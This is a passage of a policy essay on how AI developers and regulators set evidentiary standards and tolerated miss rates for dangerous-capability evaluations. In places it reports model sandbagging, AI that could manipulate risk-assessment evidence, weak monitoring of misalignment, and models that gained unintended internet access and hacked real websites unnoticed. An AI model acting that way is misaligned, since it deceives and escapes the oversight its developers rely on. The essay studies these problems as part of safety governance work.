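| "clear evidence" | Whether Anthropic is far enough ahead to have to delay | Unnecessary delay |

Combined with the others, the last row makes it fairly easy to announce that a model has crossed the threshold but harder to trigger the duty to stop. A merely plausible cause can be enough to put a model above the threshold, but Anthropic then has to delay only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, which it will often lack for their unreleased models. Anthropic might reply that an unnecessary announcement does much less harm than an unnecessary pause, and that it remains free to pause anyway. It is fair to weigh the two kinds of error by their harm, though the policy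 doesn't present its rules that way.

Anthropic also requires stronger evidence when the danger is greater. For AI systems that might sabotage the company's work, it accepts a fairly simple case when the risk is "merely plausible". Once AI does much of the research behind the risk assessment and could manipulate the evidence, Anthropic asks for "very high evidentiary standards". This is consistent with Rudner's view, but "very high" means little without a specified level.

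### What a number does not settle

The history of the same threshold shows that adding a number does not by itself remove vagueness. In 2025, Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of average progress within a single year. It estimated average progress as a 35× increase in effective compute per year, so two years' worth would be about 1,000×. The 35× came from multiplying three estimates: 4.2 for growth in computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after the main training. The last estimate was informal, and if it had been 2 instead of 3, the threshold would have been about 550×.

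Readers of version 3.0 then asked what had to double. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress in AI capabilities, since doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. In July, it considered a case in which AI tools keep progress at its usual pace by making up for a slowdown elsewhere that would otherwise have cut it in half. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of speeding up. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

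OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would be reached much later than Anthropic's doubling, although the two companies don't measure quite the same thing. If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic's threshold could be met while OpenAI's was still far off. OpenAI calls its figure a lagging indicator and has a second test meant to give earlier warning, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but it doesn't state how it would recognise one.

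Even so, people could notice these problems because the definitions were specific enough to dispute. The phrase "strong argument" doesn't specify a calculation that readers could check for ambiguity.

### OpenAI's precision and recall

OpenAI's framework comes closest to naming the two error rates. Its stated aim is tests that give "high precision and high recall" indications of whether a model has reached a threshold. *Recall* is the share of dangerous models that the tests flag, so a recall of 95% means a miss rate of 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, which depends partly on the false alarm rate and partly on how common dangerous models are.

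If tests catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, their precision (the share of flagged models that are dangerous) is 50% when 10 models in 100 are dangerous and 90% when half are. Precision would change as models improved even if the tests stayed the same, so a company that wanted to commit to a number should choose a false alarm rate instead.

OpenAI gives no figure for either, and "high" could mean 80% or 99.9%. Nor does the framework state which matters more when they conflict.

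Automated tests come first, and OpenAI sets their "indicative thresholds" (called test cutoffs here) before testing. If a model stays below them, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a second stage, a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The final determination also reflects "holistic judgment" about all the evidence. The CEO, or someone the CEO names, can reject the group's advice, and OpenAI's board can reverse the decision.

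OpenAI regards the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. This is hard to reconcile with clearing a model because its automated scores were low. A low score is good evidence of low capability only if the cutoffs leave room for better elicitation later, and OpenAI doesn't say how much room they leave. The framework is more cautious about sandbagging, since OpenAI may use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it can't overcome the sandbagging.

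The framework also contains no general rule about who bears the burden of proof on capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) stated that the company could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in its Astra model, which is the wording a tester who presumes danger would use. But the framework does not require OpenAI to presume danger in future assessments.

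OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets an explicit burden of proof for another kind of alarm, raised by a system that monitors models during training. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts several teams, who have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule specifies the default, the standard of proof and the deadline in a few lines. Such a rule is easier to write for a training run, which the company can restart the next day, than for a product with many users. But a similar rule for capability tests could require, for example, that a model keep its strong safeguards unless the advisers agree by a certain date that it doesn't need them.

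The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the 2025 framework clearer than its predecessor, but says the sections on safeguards mostly don't address the level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI does plan to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but as with the indicative thresholds, the framework doesn't give the number.

### Reasons to leave numbers out

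Anthropic's main argument is that tests go out of date. Its five autonomy tasks were placeholders from the start. One depended on the design of Anthropic's own software interface, and Anthropic warned that the task would need recalibrating if that design changed much. Within about a year it had replaced the tasks with ones it considered a stronger assessment, and then admitted that its policy could be read as requiring a formal update first. If the board has to approve every change of test, a company may keep using a bad test to avoid the trouble of replacing it.

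A fixed test can also be wrong in either direction. Anthropic dropped its preset tests partly because they might miss new risks or trigger well below the level of real concern.

Numeric cutoffs can also be gamed. A team under pressure to release a model could pick tasks the model is bad at, put less effort into elicitation, or keep adjusting the model until it scores just below the cutoff. The team would then meet the written standard but defeat its purpose. A reviewer can object to these tactics only if the framework requires a strong argument rather than just a score below the cutoff.

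Some details would be dangerous to publish. In 2025, Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive but planned to share it with government AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

### Reasons to state them

The main danger of an unstated standard is that it can change once the results are in. Even honest people who have spent a year building a model will tend to find the evidence for its safety stronger than they would have beforehand. Under version 3.4, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer see the results before they judge whether the risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

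Companies can change stated numbers too, but outsiders can see the change. When Anthropic lowered the number of critical failures that would count as notable in its virus trials from 4.5 to 1.8, readers could compare the two figures and ask why. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests had failed to establish the 6× buffer in its policy. It could find and report that lapse only because the policy stated a number. A company whose policy requires only a strong argument seems unlikely to report that its argument fell slightly short.

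The personal commentary *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that people easily got the impression that the company had made a more binding promise than it had. This is a good reason not to rely on a number as a guarantee, but it doesn't make the number useless. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to replace a test that proved overly conservative, but it had to investigate, update the public document and get the board's approval before training continued. A company that follows those steps can still change its mind, but the public can see the change.

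The arguments about ageing and gaming are much stronger against test cutoffs than against error rates. A cutoff such as "half of these five tasks" becomes obsolete when the tasks do, but an error limit such as "no more than 1 in 20 models above the threshold may pass" would keep its meaning even if the company replaced every test. An error rate is also harder to game with weak elicitation, because weak elicitation raises the miss rate and makes the limit harder to meet.

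The best argument against stating an error rate in these frameworks is that nobody could verify it. Showing a 5% miss rate with known cases would take about 59 dangerous models, and no company has that many. A stated rate for bioweapons would rest largely on judgment and might seem more precise than it is. But a company that requires a "strong argument" relies on the same judgment. If it asked to be 95% sure, its reviewers could at least each give a probability and compare it with that figure, and a critic who wanted 99.9% would know what the disagreement was about.

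Companies could also keep their cutoffs flexible by writing a new test plan for each model, including cutoffs and target error rates, and giving a copy to an outside reviewer before testing starts. This would add little work, since OpenAI already sets its indicative thresholds in advance and Anthropic registered its cutoffs for the Opus 4.5 trial. Sensitive details could stay private. If a test proved to be flawed, the company could still overrule it, but would have to explain why to a reviewer who had seen the original cutoff.

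## How companies have decided when tests were inconclusive

Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish how often they would accept a test missing a dangerous capability, but every decision they make on inconclusive evidence limits what that rate could be. In 2025, both companies treated models as dangerous in biology without having shown that they were. In 2026, Anthropic was slower to warn about models' ability to do AI research, although its own estimate was almost exactly at the threshold.

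### Claude Opus 4 and the "zone of ambiguity"

In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards without establishing that it had crossed the capability threshold, but released Claude Sonnet 4 with basic ones. In the bioweapon planning trial, Opus 4 scored 2.53× and Sonnet 4 scored 1.70×, both within the 2.8× that the company had called acceptable.

Anthropic's cutoff for this trial was, in effect, somewhere between the two scores. For a rough calculation, suppose a model's true uplift is 2.8× and the published margins describe the spread among participants. A trial of this size would miss that model less than 1% of the time with a cutoff just above 1.70×, about 30% of the time with one just below 2.53×, and about half the time with the published cutoff of 2.8×. Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its published cutoff implied, but we can't tell whether the miss rate it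 accepted was closer to 1% or 30%. It also weighed other tests, so the whole assessment could have a different miss rate.

By February 2026, Anthropic was describing biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high, and the eight-week laboratory trial hadn't resolved the question. In such cases the company applied the safeguards anyway. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act, but conceded that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for action.

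According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the models there. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors' red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

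The strength of this clean result also depends on the sample. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, and misuse would be hardest to recognise among transcripts of people asking dangerous questions for work. If a sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts contains no misuse, as many as 34 of the 378 still could, at 95% confidence. The result also depends on how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Its decision to presume danger in May 2025 may have been right, but it gave the public little protection on those platforms.

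### OpenAI's precautionary classification

OpenAI faced a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of that level. Its framework didn't require it to presume danger, so OpenAI chose to do so for this one release.

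The choice is easy to defend under the cost-ratio rule. Someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm should raise the alarm once the chance of danger exceeds about 9%, which requires far less than definitive evidence. OpenAI had already said that it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach this level, so it probably thought the danger fairly likely before testing.

OpenAI took a more expensive precaution in August 2026. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 10 Aug–14 Aug 2026* (2026) reported that the company had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal evaluations found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. The newsletter's headline was that Astra had crossed the "critical" threshold, whereas OpenAI had written that it could not rule this out. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's tolerance for error, because a company that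 pauses when it can't rule out danger accepts fewer missed dangers than one that waits for proof might.

### The AI research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation as a plausible cause. Over three months in 2026, its position went from "not yet" to "met":

| Date | Document | Position |
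|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | AI is making research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast |
| 14 August | Private version of the report | Just below double, but more than double is plausible |
| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | Models may plausibly have crossed it by 15 July |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model is below it, but the assessment is uncertain |
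| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it, based on expected progress |

The public and private versions of the August report differed in how much doubt they conveyed. SiliconANGLE noted that even in the public version, Anthropic was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97×, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

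That criticism seems fair, because nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%. METR had three months of access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

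If we take METR's range at face value, the odds that the pace had at least doubled by October were about even. They were probably lower for July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July, but Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Suppose the chance that they had was one in three. Under the cost-ratio rule, "not yet" is then the right verdict only if a miss is at most twice as bad as a false alarm.

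A ratio that low may still be reasonable for an early warning. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, so the main harm from a miss would have been lost time to prepare. If the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, Anthropic declared it almost four months late. With progress at double speed, that delay would cover nearly eight months of progress at the old pace.

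The estimates also kept rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists a speed-up of at least 1.5× in one Anthropic system card, about 1.7× in a later one, and METR's figure of 1.9×, all within about six weeks. If the true pace is steady, an unbiased method should produce downward revisions about as often as upward ones. Two upward revisions are weak evidence of bias, and the true pace may have been rising, but either explanation is a reason to raise the alarm before the central estimate reaches 2×.

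Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, four days before the company declared it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up in October to AI, which easily satisfies the policy's condition that AI be a plausible cause. Whether progress doubled is more open to dispute. The policy requires progress to be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period before AI contributed much, and METR acknowledged that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

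On 10 November, Anthropic relied on the word "expect" in its policy. It based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not claim to have observed the doubling in current ones. This doesn't contradict the system card published the day before, which, as Zinner points out, was about a single model. Using a forecast allows an earlier warning, and Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards.

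Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast because the company has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much faster it expects progress to become. It also redacted forecasts from METR's assessment, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Its reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic could still let METR publish the forecasts after the models are released, when the forecasts would be less sensitive. Readers could then see whether they tend to cause false alarms or misses.

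### Agreeing with a verdict but doubting the method

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR accepted the claim but thought Anthropic's methods would miss a real danger. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

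In October, METR reviewed a different claim by Anthropic, that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. But they considered the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Their review was fairly quick and based only on the internal version of the report. Examples in that version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

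These views are consistent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk is not low, and that an assessment would conclude "low" 90% of the time if the risk is low and 60% of the time if it is not. A verdict of "low" would then reduce the chance that the risk is not low only from 5% to about 3.4%. The verdict is very probably correct, but mostly because the risk was already likely to be low before the assessment. If a more capable model raised the starting figure to 30%, the same verdict from the same assessment would leave a 22% chance that the risk is not low. So METR's agreement about the July models is little reason to trust Anthropic's next verdict.

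Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. The three incidents give some direct evidence of what Anthropic's monitoring misses, since its ordinary checks caught none of them at the time. But three cases are too few to estimate a miss rate, because checks that catch 63% of such incidents would still miss three in a row about 5% of the time.

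In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because of uncertainty after recent incidents. Senior people at the company disagreed about the change. Anthropic took the same kind of precaution with Opus 4, except that changing the rating added no safeguards.

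### When precaution is cheap

Anthropic reported that it had introduced the 2025 safeguards "at reasonable costs" to its operations, which made caution an easier choice. If it thought Opus 4 had a 20% chance of being dangerous, its decision to raise the alarm shows only that it considered a miss at least four times as bad as an unnecessary set of filters. It would have made the same decision if it considered a miss 10,000 times as bad. In general, raising the alarm puts a lower limit on how bad a company considers a miss relative to a false alarm, and clearing a model puts an upper limit on it.

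Cases in which the precaution is burdensome are more informative, and the record in them is mixed. Anthropic warned in February 2026 that its policy's protections for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic rewrote the policy before its models became that capable. It argued that the alternative was to define the higher standards so loosely that they would be easy to meet. That may be true, but the company avoided choosing between a burdensome precaution and breaking its own rule. OpenAI's pause on Astra is better evidence that a company will accept a substantial burden while it is still in doubt.

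Companies can also change the threshold itself. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel biological weapons. By August, Anthropic thought its models might significantly help such groups, but it had changed the threshold from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so the models were still below it. The new wording may describe the danger better, but someone who read only the two verdicts would not know that the evidence had become more worrying. Mowshowitz expects companies to redefine a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and would rather they honoured it even then.

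All four cases come from two companies that published their doubts. A company that wrongly clears a model without noticing anything odd has no doubts to publish, so studying more cases like these would not give us a miss rate. We also can't count false alarms, because we don't know whether Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent was above its threshold. The cases do show that both companies will sometimes act without proof of danger.

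A 2024 criticism on the blog that Cotra edits anticipated much of this. Its premise was that failing a capability test is reassuring, but passing one doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Suppose 95% of dangerous models and 70% of harmless ones pass a virology quiz. Failing then cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to a sixth of what they were, while passing raises them by only about a third. Companies respond to passes by writing harder tests, and models pass those too. The criticism warned that models might soon match experts on every available test while decision-makers still considered the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. Anthropic's later account of its biology tests is close to this. However, the criticism is too generous about failed tests, because a model can also fail when testers elicit its abilities poorly.

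The proposed remedy was to start from a test convincing enough to justify those measures. Non-experts would get $50,000 and perhaps three months to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish, and half of them would have AI. Someone would still have to decide beforehand whether a success rate of 5% was alarming or only one of 50%. The eight-week laboratory trial was a smaller version of this idea. At the same cost per person, a trial large enough to detect a doubling from 5% to 10% would cost roughly $11 million. That is a lot for a single test, but probably far less than it would cost to delay a leading model for months on evidence that few people find convincing.

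## Who should set the tolerated error rate

When tests were inconclusive, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how much doubt to accept. Most of the people who could be harmed by a missed danger had no say. European and American lawmakers now regulate the most advanced models, but they let the companies decide how often a test may miss a dangerous capability. Public bodies set comparable limits for medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors.

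### Who decides inside the companies

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final decision** | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | CEO or someone the CEO names | An unnamed "governance function" |
| **Role of the board** | Must approve if the case leans on competitors' risks | Can reverse a decision | Not stated |
| **Outside review** | Required in one situation | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | "Where appropriate" |

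At Anthropic, the two executives normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, about a risk report only after they have approved it. The board and the trust must both approve any decision to proceed that depends heavily on "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. This check is sensible because a company could make that argument about almost any model once a rival has released a similar one. But the executives don't need this approval to conclude that a model is below a capability threshold, even if they base that conclusion on a weak test.

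Anthropic must get a public outside review if it concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and its redactions would prevent readers from judging the risk. Because Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, wrongly judging a model to be below it would also remove the requirement for the review most likely to catch the mistake. The trust can ask for a review at any other time, which partly addresses this problem.

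OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses the chair, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". An adviser who hopes to be reappointed has some reason not to delay a release. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

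The companies also write the rules they apply. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI made the cautious decision to place Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, but it did so under the existing framework, which it had expected to update first.

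Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". Elsewhere, Google (2026) writes that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases and that a council of senior managers and directors complements it. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the framework doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

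These gaps matter because Google can raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level and the risks are acceptable. Doing so may be right if the threshold causes false alarms, but outsiders can't tell who made the change. Google itself also weighs the downsides for society. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends against the higher levels of security, partly because of "the resulting costs to innovation". This balance may be right, but people who would suffer from the attacks might choose a different one.

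### What current law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, each company should define measurable risk tiers, explain which risks it would accept, and leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. The chapter also treats large enough samples and measurements of statistical significance and power as signs of a sound evaluation. But it sets no minimum power, so a company that finds its test has 30% power can't compare that figure with a legal standard.

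OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the EU code and California's law, contains little more detail. It covers risks such as contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, but doesn't specify what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. Its one example of a safety margin is that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Neither this document nor the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to do so in future.

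METR (2025) wrote a template framework based mainly on the EU code, but said it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels. That doubt is only weak evidence about the code itself, because METR also said the template might not fully comply with it.

EU law also limits how strict a regulator can be. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that any evaluation the EU requires must be suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation is suitable only if it provides enough information about the risk, necessary only if no equally effective evaluation would be less burdensome, and balanced only if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit.

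The same error rate could pass this test in one field and fail it in another. Suppose a regulator wants to cut a miss rate from 2.5% to 0.5%. An automated hacking test that looks for a 1% success rate would need 528 attempts without a success instead of 368, and the extra attempts may cost very little. The uplift trial described earlier, with a margin of 5 percentage points and 300 people in each group, would need about 150 more people in each group. At the cost per person of the eight-week laboratory trial, adding them would cost nearly $4 million.

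Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the EU's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity, suggest starting with cheap tests and requiring harder ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. In their cybersecurity example, the cheapest test shows the model which lines of code contain the flaw. A model that still fails is unlikely to succeed against a real target. This saves money, but a dangerous model that the first test clears never reaches the later ones. If each of two stages misses 5% of the dangerous models that reach it, the procedure misses almost 10% overall.

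They also think regulators should weigh the burden of a test against the developer's size. That is fair when choosing between tests that give the same information. But a developer's small size is a poor reason to accept a higher miss rate, because it doesn't reduce the harm a dangerous model can do.

American state laws focus on disclosure. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an Illinois law that will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws sets a maximum miss rate. Unless auditors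 have another standard, they can check only whether a company followed its own policy.

California can also fine a large developer for not following its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company that promised to miss no more than 1 dangerous model in 20 would be easier to fine than one that promised a "strong argument".

### The burden of proof in Anthropic's bill

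In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), under the bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would therefore have the burden of proof, and the model would stay available if the evidence was unclear.

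Suppose a court let the government block a model only if a catastrophe was more likely than not, the usual standard in American civil cases. That 50% threshold makes sense if clearing a dangerous model is no worse than blocking a safe one. Someone who thinks it is 100 times worse would want to act once the chance of danger exceeded about 1%. If the chance were 20%, the government would lose in court, even though most people worried about pandemics would want some precaution.

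The word "imminent" makes the government's task even harder. A capability test can show that a novice could use a model to make a weapon, but not that anyone is about to do so. By the time the government had evidence of a particular plot, blocking the model might come too late to help.

There is a good argument for such a demanding standard. Blocking a product that millions of people use is a drastic step, and a government could abuse the power to punish a company it disliked. A court hearing protects against that. But the standard suits an emergency power much better than the ordinary decision about which safeguards a new model needs, where the government could ask for less evidence because it would be imposing less. In the earlier example, the filter is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.1%, but the six-month hold is worthwhile only if it is above about 9%.

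Under its policy from October 2024, Anthropic had to show that its own models were far from dangerous. Its bill would put the burden of proof on the government instead. A company can, without contradiction, hold itself to a stricter standard than it wants courts to enforce, but its competitors would have to meet only the legal standard.

### Who has the best claim to decide

Developers know the most about their models. They can train a model further to bring out hidden abilities, they know which elicitation methods they skipped, and they can reach a decision in days. An outsider might unknowingly set an error rate that nobody could test for before the next model came out.

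The company's conflict of interest is just as obvious, and its effect can be large even if everyone there is honest. Suppose that, for the public, a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If the company would bear 1% of the harm from a miss but all of the harm from a false alarm, a miss is only 10 times as bad for the company. In the worked example with a 10% prior, the company would be satisfied after 1 clean attempt, while the public would want 45.

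Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger expensive protections or even a pause. They consider the newer policy more honest, but expect Anthropic to be "grading its own homework" until suitable outside reviewers exist. Competition adds to this pressure on every developer. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits that developers could pass only after showing their safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first cutoff or the evidence needed to pass it.

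Outside evaluators such as METR have less to gain from a release than the company does. They can find mistakes that a company's own staff overlooked, and they can compare several companies by the same standard. But they rely on what the company shows them, and they can't stop a release. Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and wants to avoid organisations that depend entirely on AI companies for their income, which leaves few reviewers to choose from.

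Even a fully informed evaluator would be a strange choice to set the error rate, because knowing how to measure a miss rate is different from knowing how many months of delayed vaccine research a small reduction in pandemic risk is worth. Evaluators also have lopsided incentives, since everyone may find out if they clear a model that contributes to a disaster, but people can rarely prove that an alarm was false. An independent evaluator might therefore be too strict, while one that needs repeat business from developers might be too lenient.

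Legislatures and regulators have the best claim to make this trade-off for other people. Voters can remove legislators, and courts can make regulators explain their decisions. Legislatures and regulators can also bind every company in their territory at once, so being careful doesn't put a developer at a disadvantage to local rivals. Anthropic seems to accept much of this. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and that countries should harmonise their standards of evidence.

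The usual objection to governments setting the rate is that they are too slow. Illinois passed its law in 2026 and will require the first audits in 2028, and companies will have released many new models by then. As with company frameworks, this slowness is a stronger argument against fixed test cutoffs than against a limit on the miss rate.

A better objection is that regulators have biases too. People tend to blame them more for approving something harmful than for delaying something useful, and Isakov and colleagues concluded that the FDA's usual standard was far too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs. A national regulator also answers only to its own citizens, although a pandemic would spread to other countries.

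The people exposed to the risk have the strongest moral claim to set the rate, since it seems wrong to impose a chance of death on someone without asking. But if everyone had to agree, one person could block any release, and letting anyone veto precautions would be just as unworkable. Surveys are more practical, and the FDA already considers studies of which risks patients would accept when it reviews some medical devices. Those patients get both the benefits and the side effects, whereas someone who never uses AI could die in a pandemic that it helped to cause. A panel asked about AI should therefore include people who would gain little from it, as well as researchers and patients who would be harmed by a false alarm. Its members could compare the harms without having to choose a significance level.

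### How other fields set their limits

In drug approval, the regulator and the company each guard against a different error. The FDA applies the 2.5% limit, mentioned earlier, on approving useless drugs. International guidance that the agency follows describes a 10–20% chance of missing a real benefit as conventional, and notes that companies have an interest in keeping it low. A company that has spent years on a drug already has reason to avoid missing a benefit, so the regulator doesn't need to require it.

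AI regulators could copy this arrangement. A developer already has good reasons to avoid false alarms, so the regulator could limit the miss rate and let the developer decide how much to spend on reducing false alarms. This would work less well where false alarms mostly hurt people other than the developer, such as researchers who lose access to a model.

Aviation regulators set a maximum failure rate. European and American guidance puts the tolerable chance of a catastrophic system failure at about one in a billion per flight hour. The European guidance explains where the figure came from:

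1. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. About a tenth of them were due to failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. New designs should do no worse.
3. Regulators assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total equally among them.

The second step is a value judgment, because regulators could have demanded that new aircraft be ten times safer than old ones. The third is a rough guess. The figure has still been useful for decades because every manufacturer works to it and the reasoning is public.

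The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a similar approach in its 1986 safety goals. For people living near a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of being killed in all other accidents. The goals are for the regulator, and a plant doesn't break the law simply by exceeding this limit, but engineers and the public can still use them to see what level of safety the commission considers acceptable.

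AI developers would find such limits much harder to meet. No aircraft manufacturer can fly the 3 billion failure-free hours needed to show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, so engineers combine the known failure rates of separate parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method works poorly for modern AI, which has no comparable history of failures, doesn't divide neatly into parts and changes with every update. It recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than as exact probabilities.

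Aviation regulators require more thorough development and checking for software whose failure would be more serious. They don't ask for a failure probability, because software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate as a pump does. AI regulators may similarly have to specify how thorough the elicitation and review must be where nobody can measure a test's miss rate.

A failure rate averaged over ordinary use is a poor measure of the risk from deliberate misuse. If a filter fails on one phrasing in 10,000, an ordinary user will almost never find the gap by accident, but an attacker can search for it and tell others.

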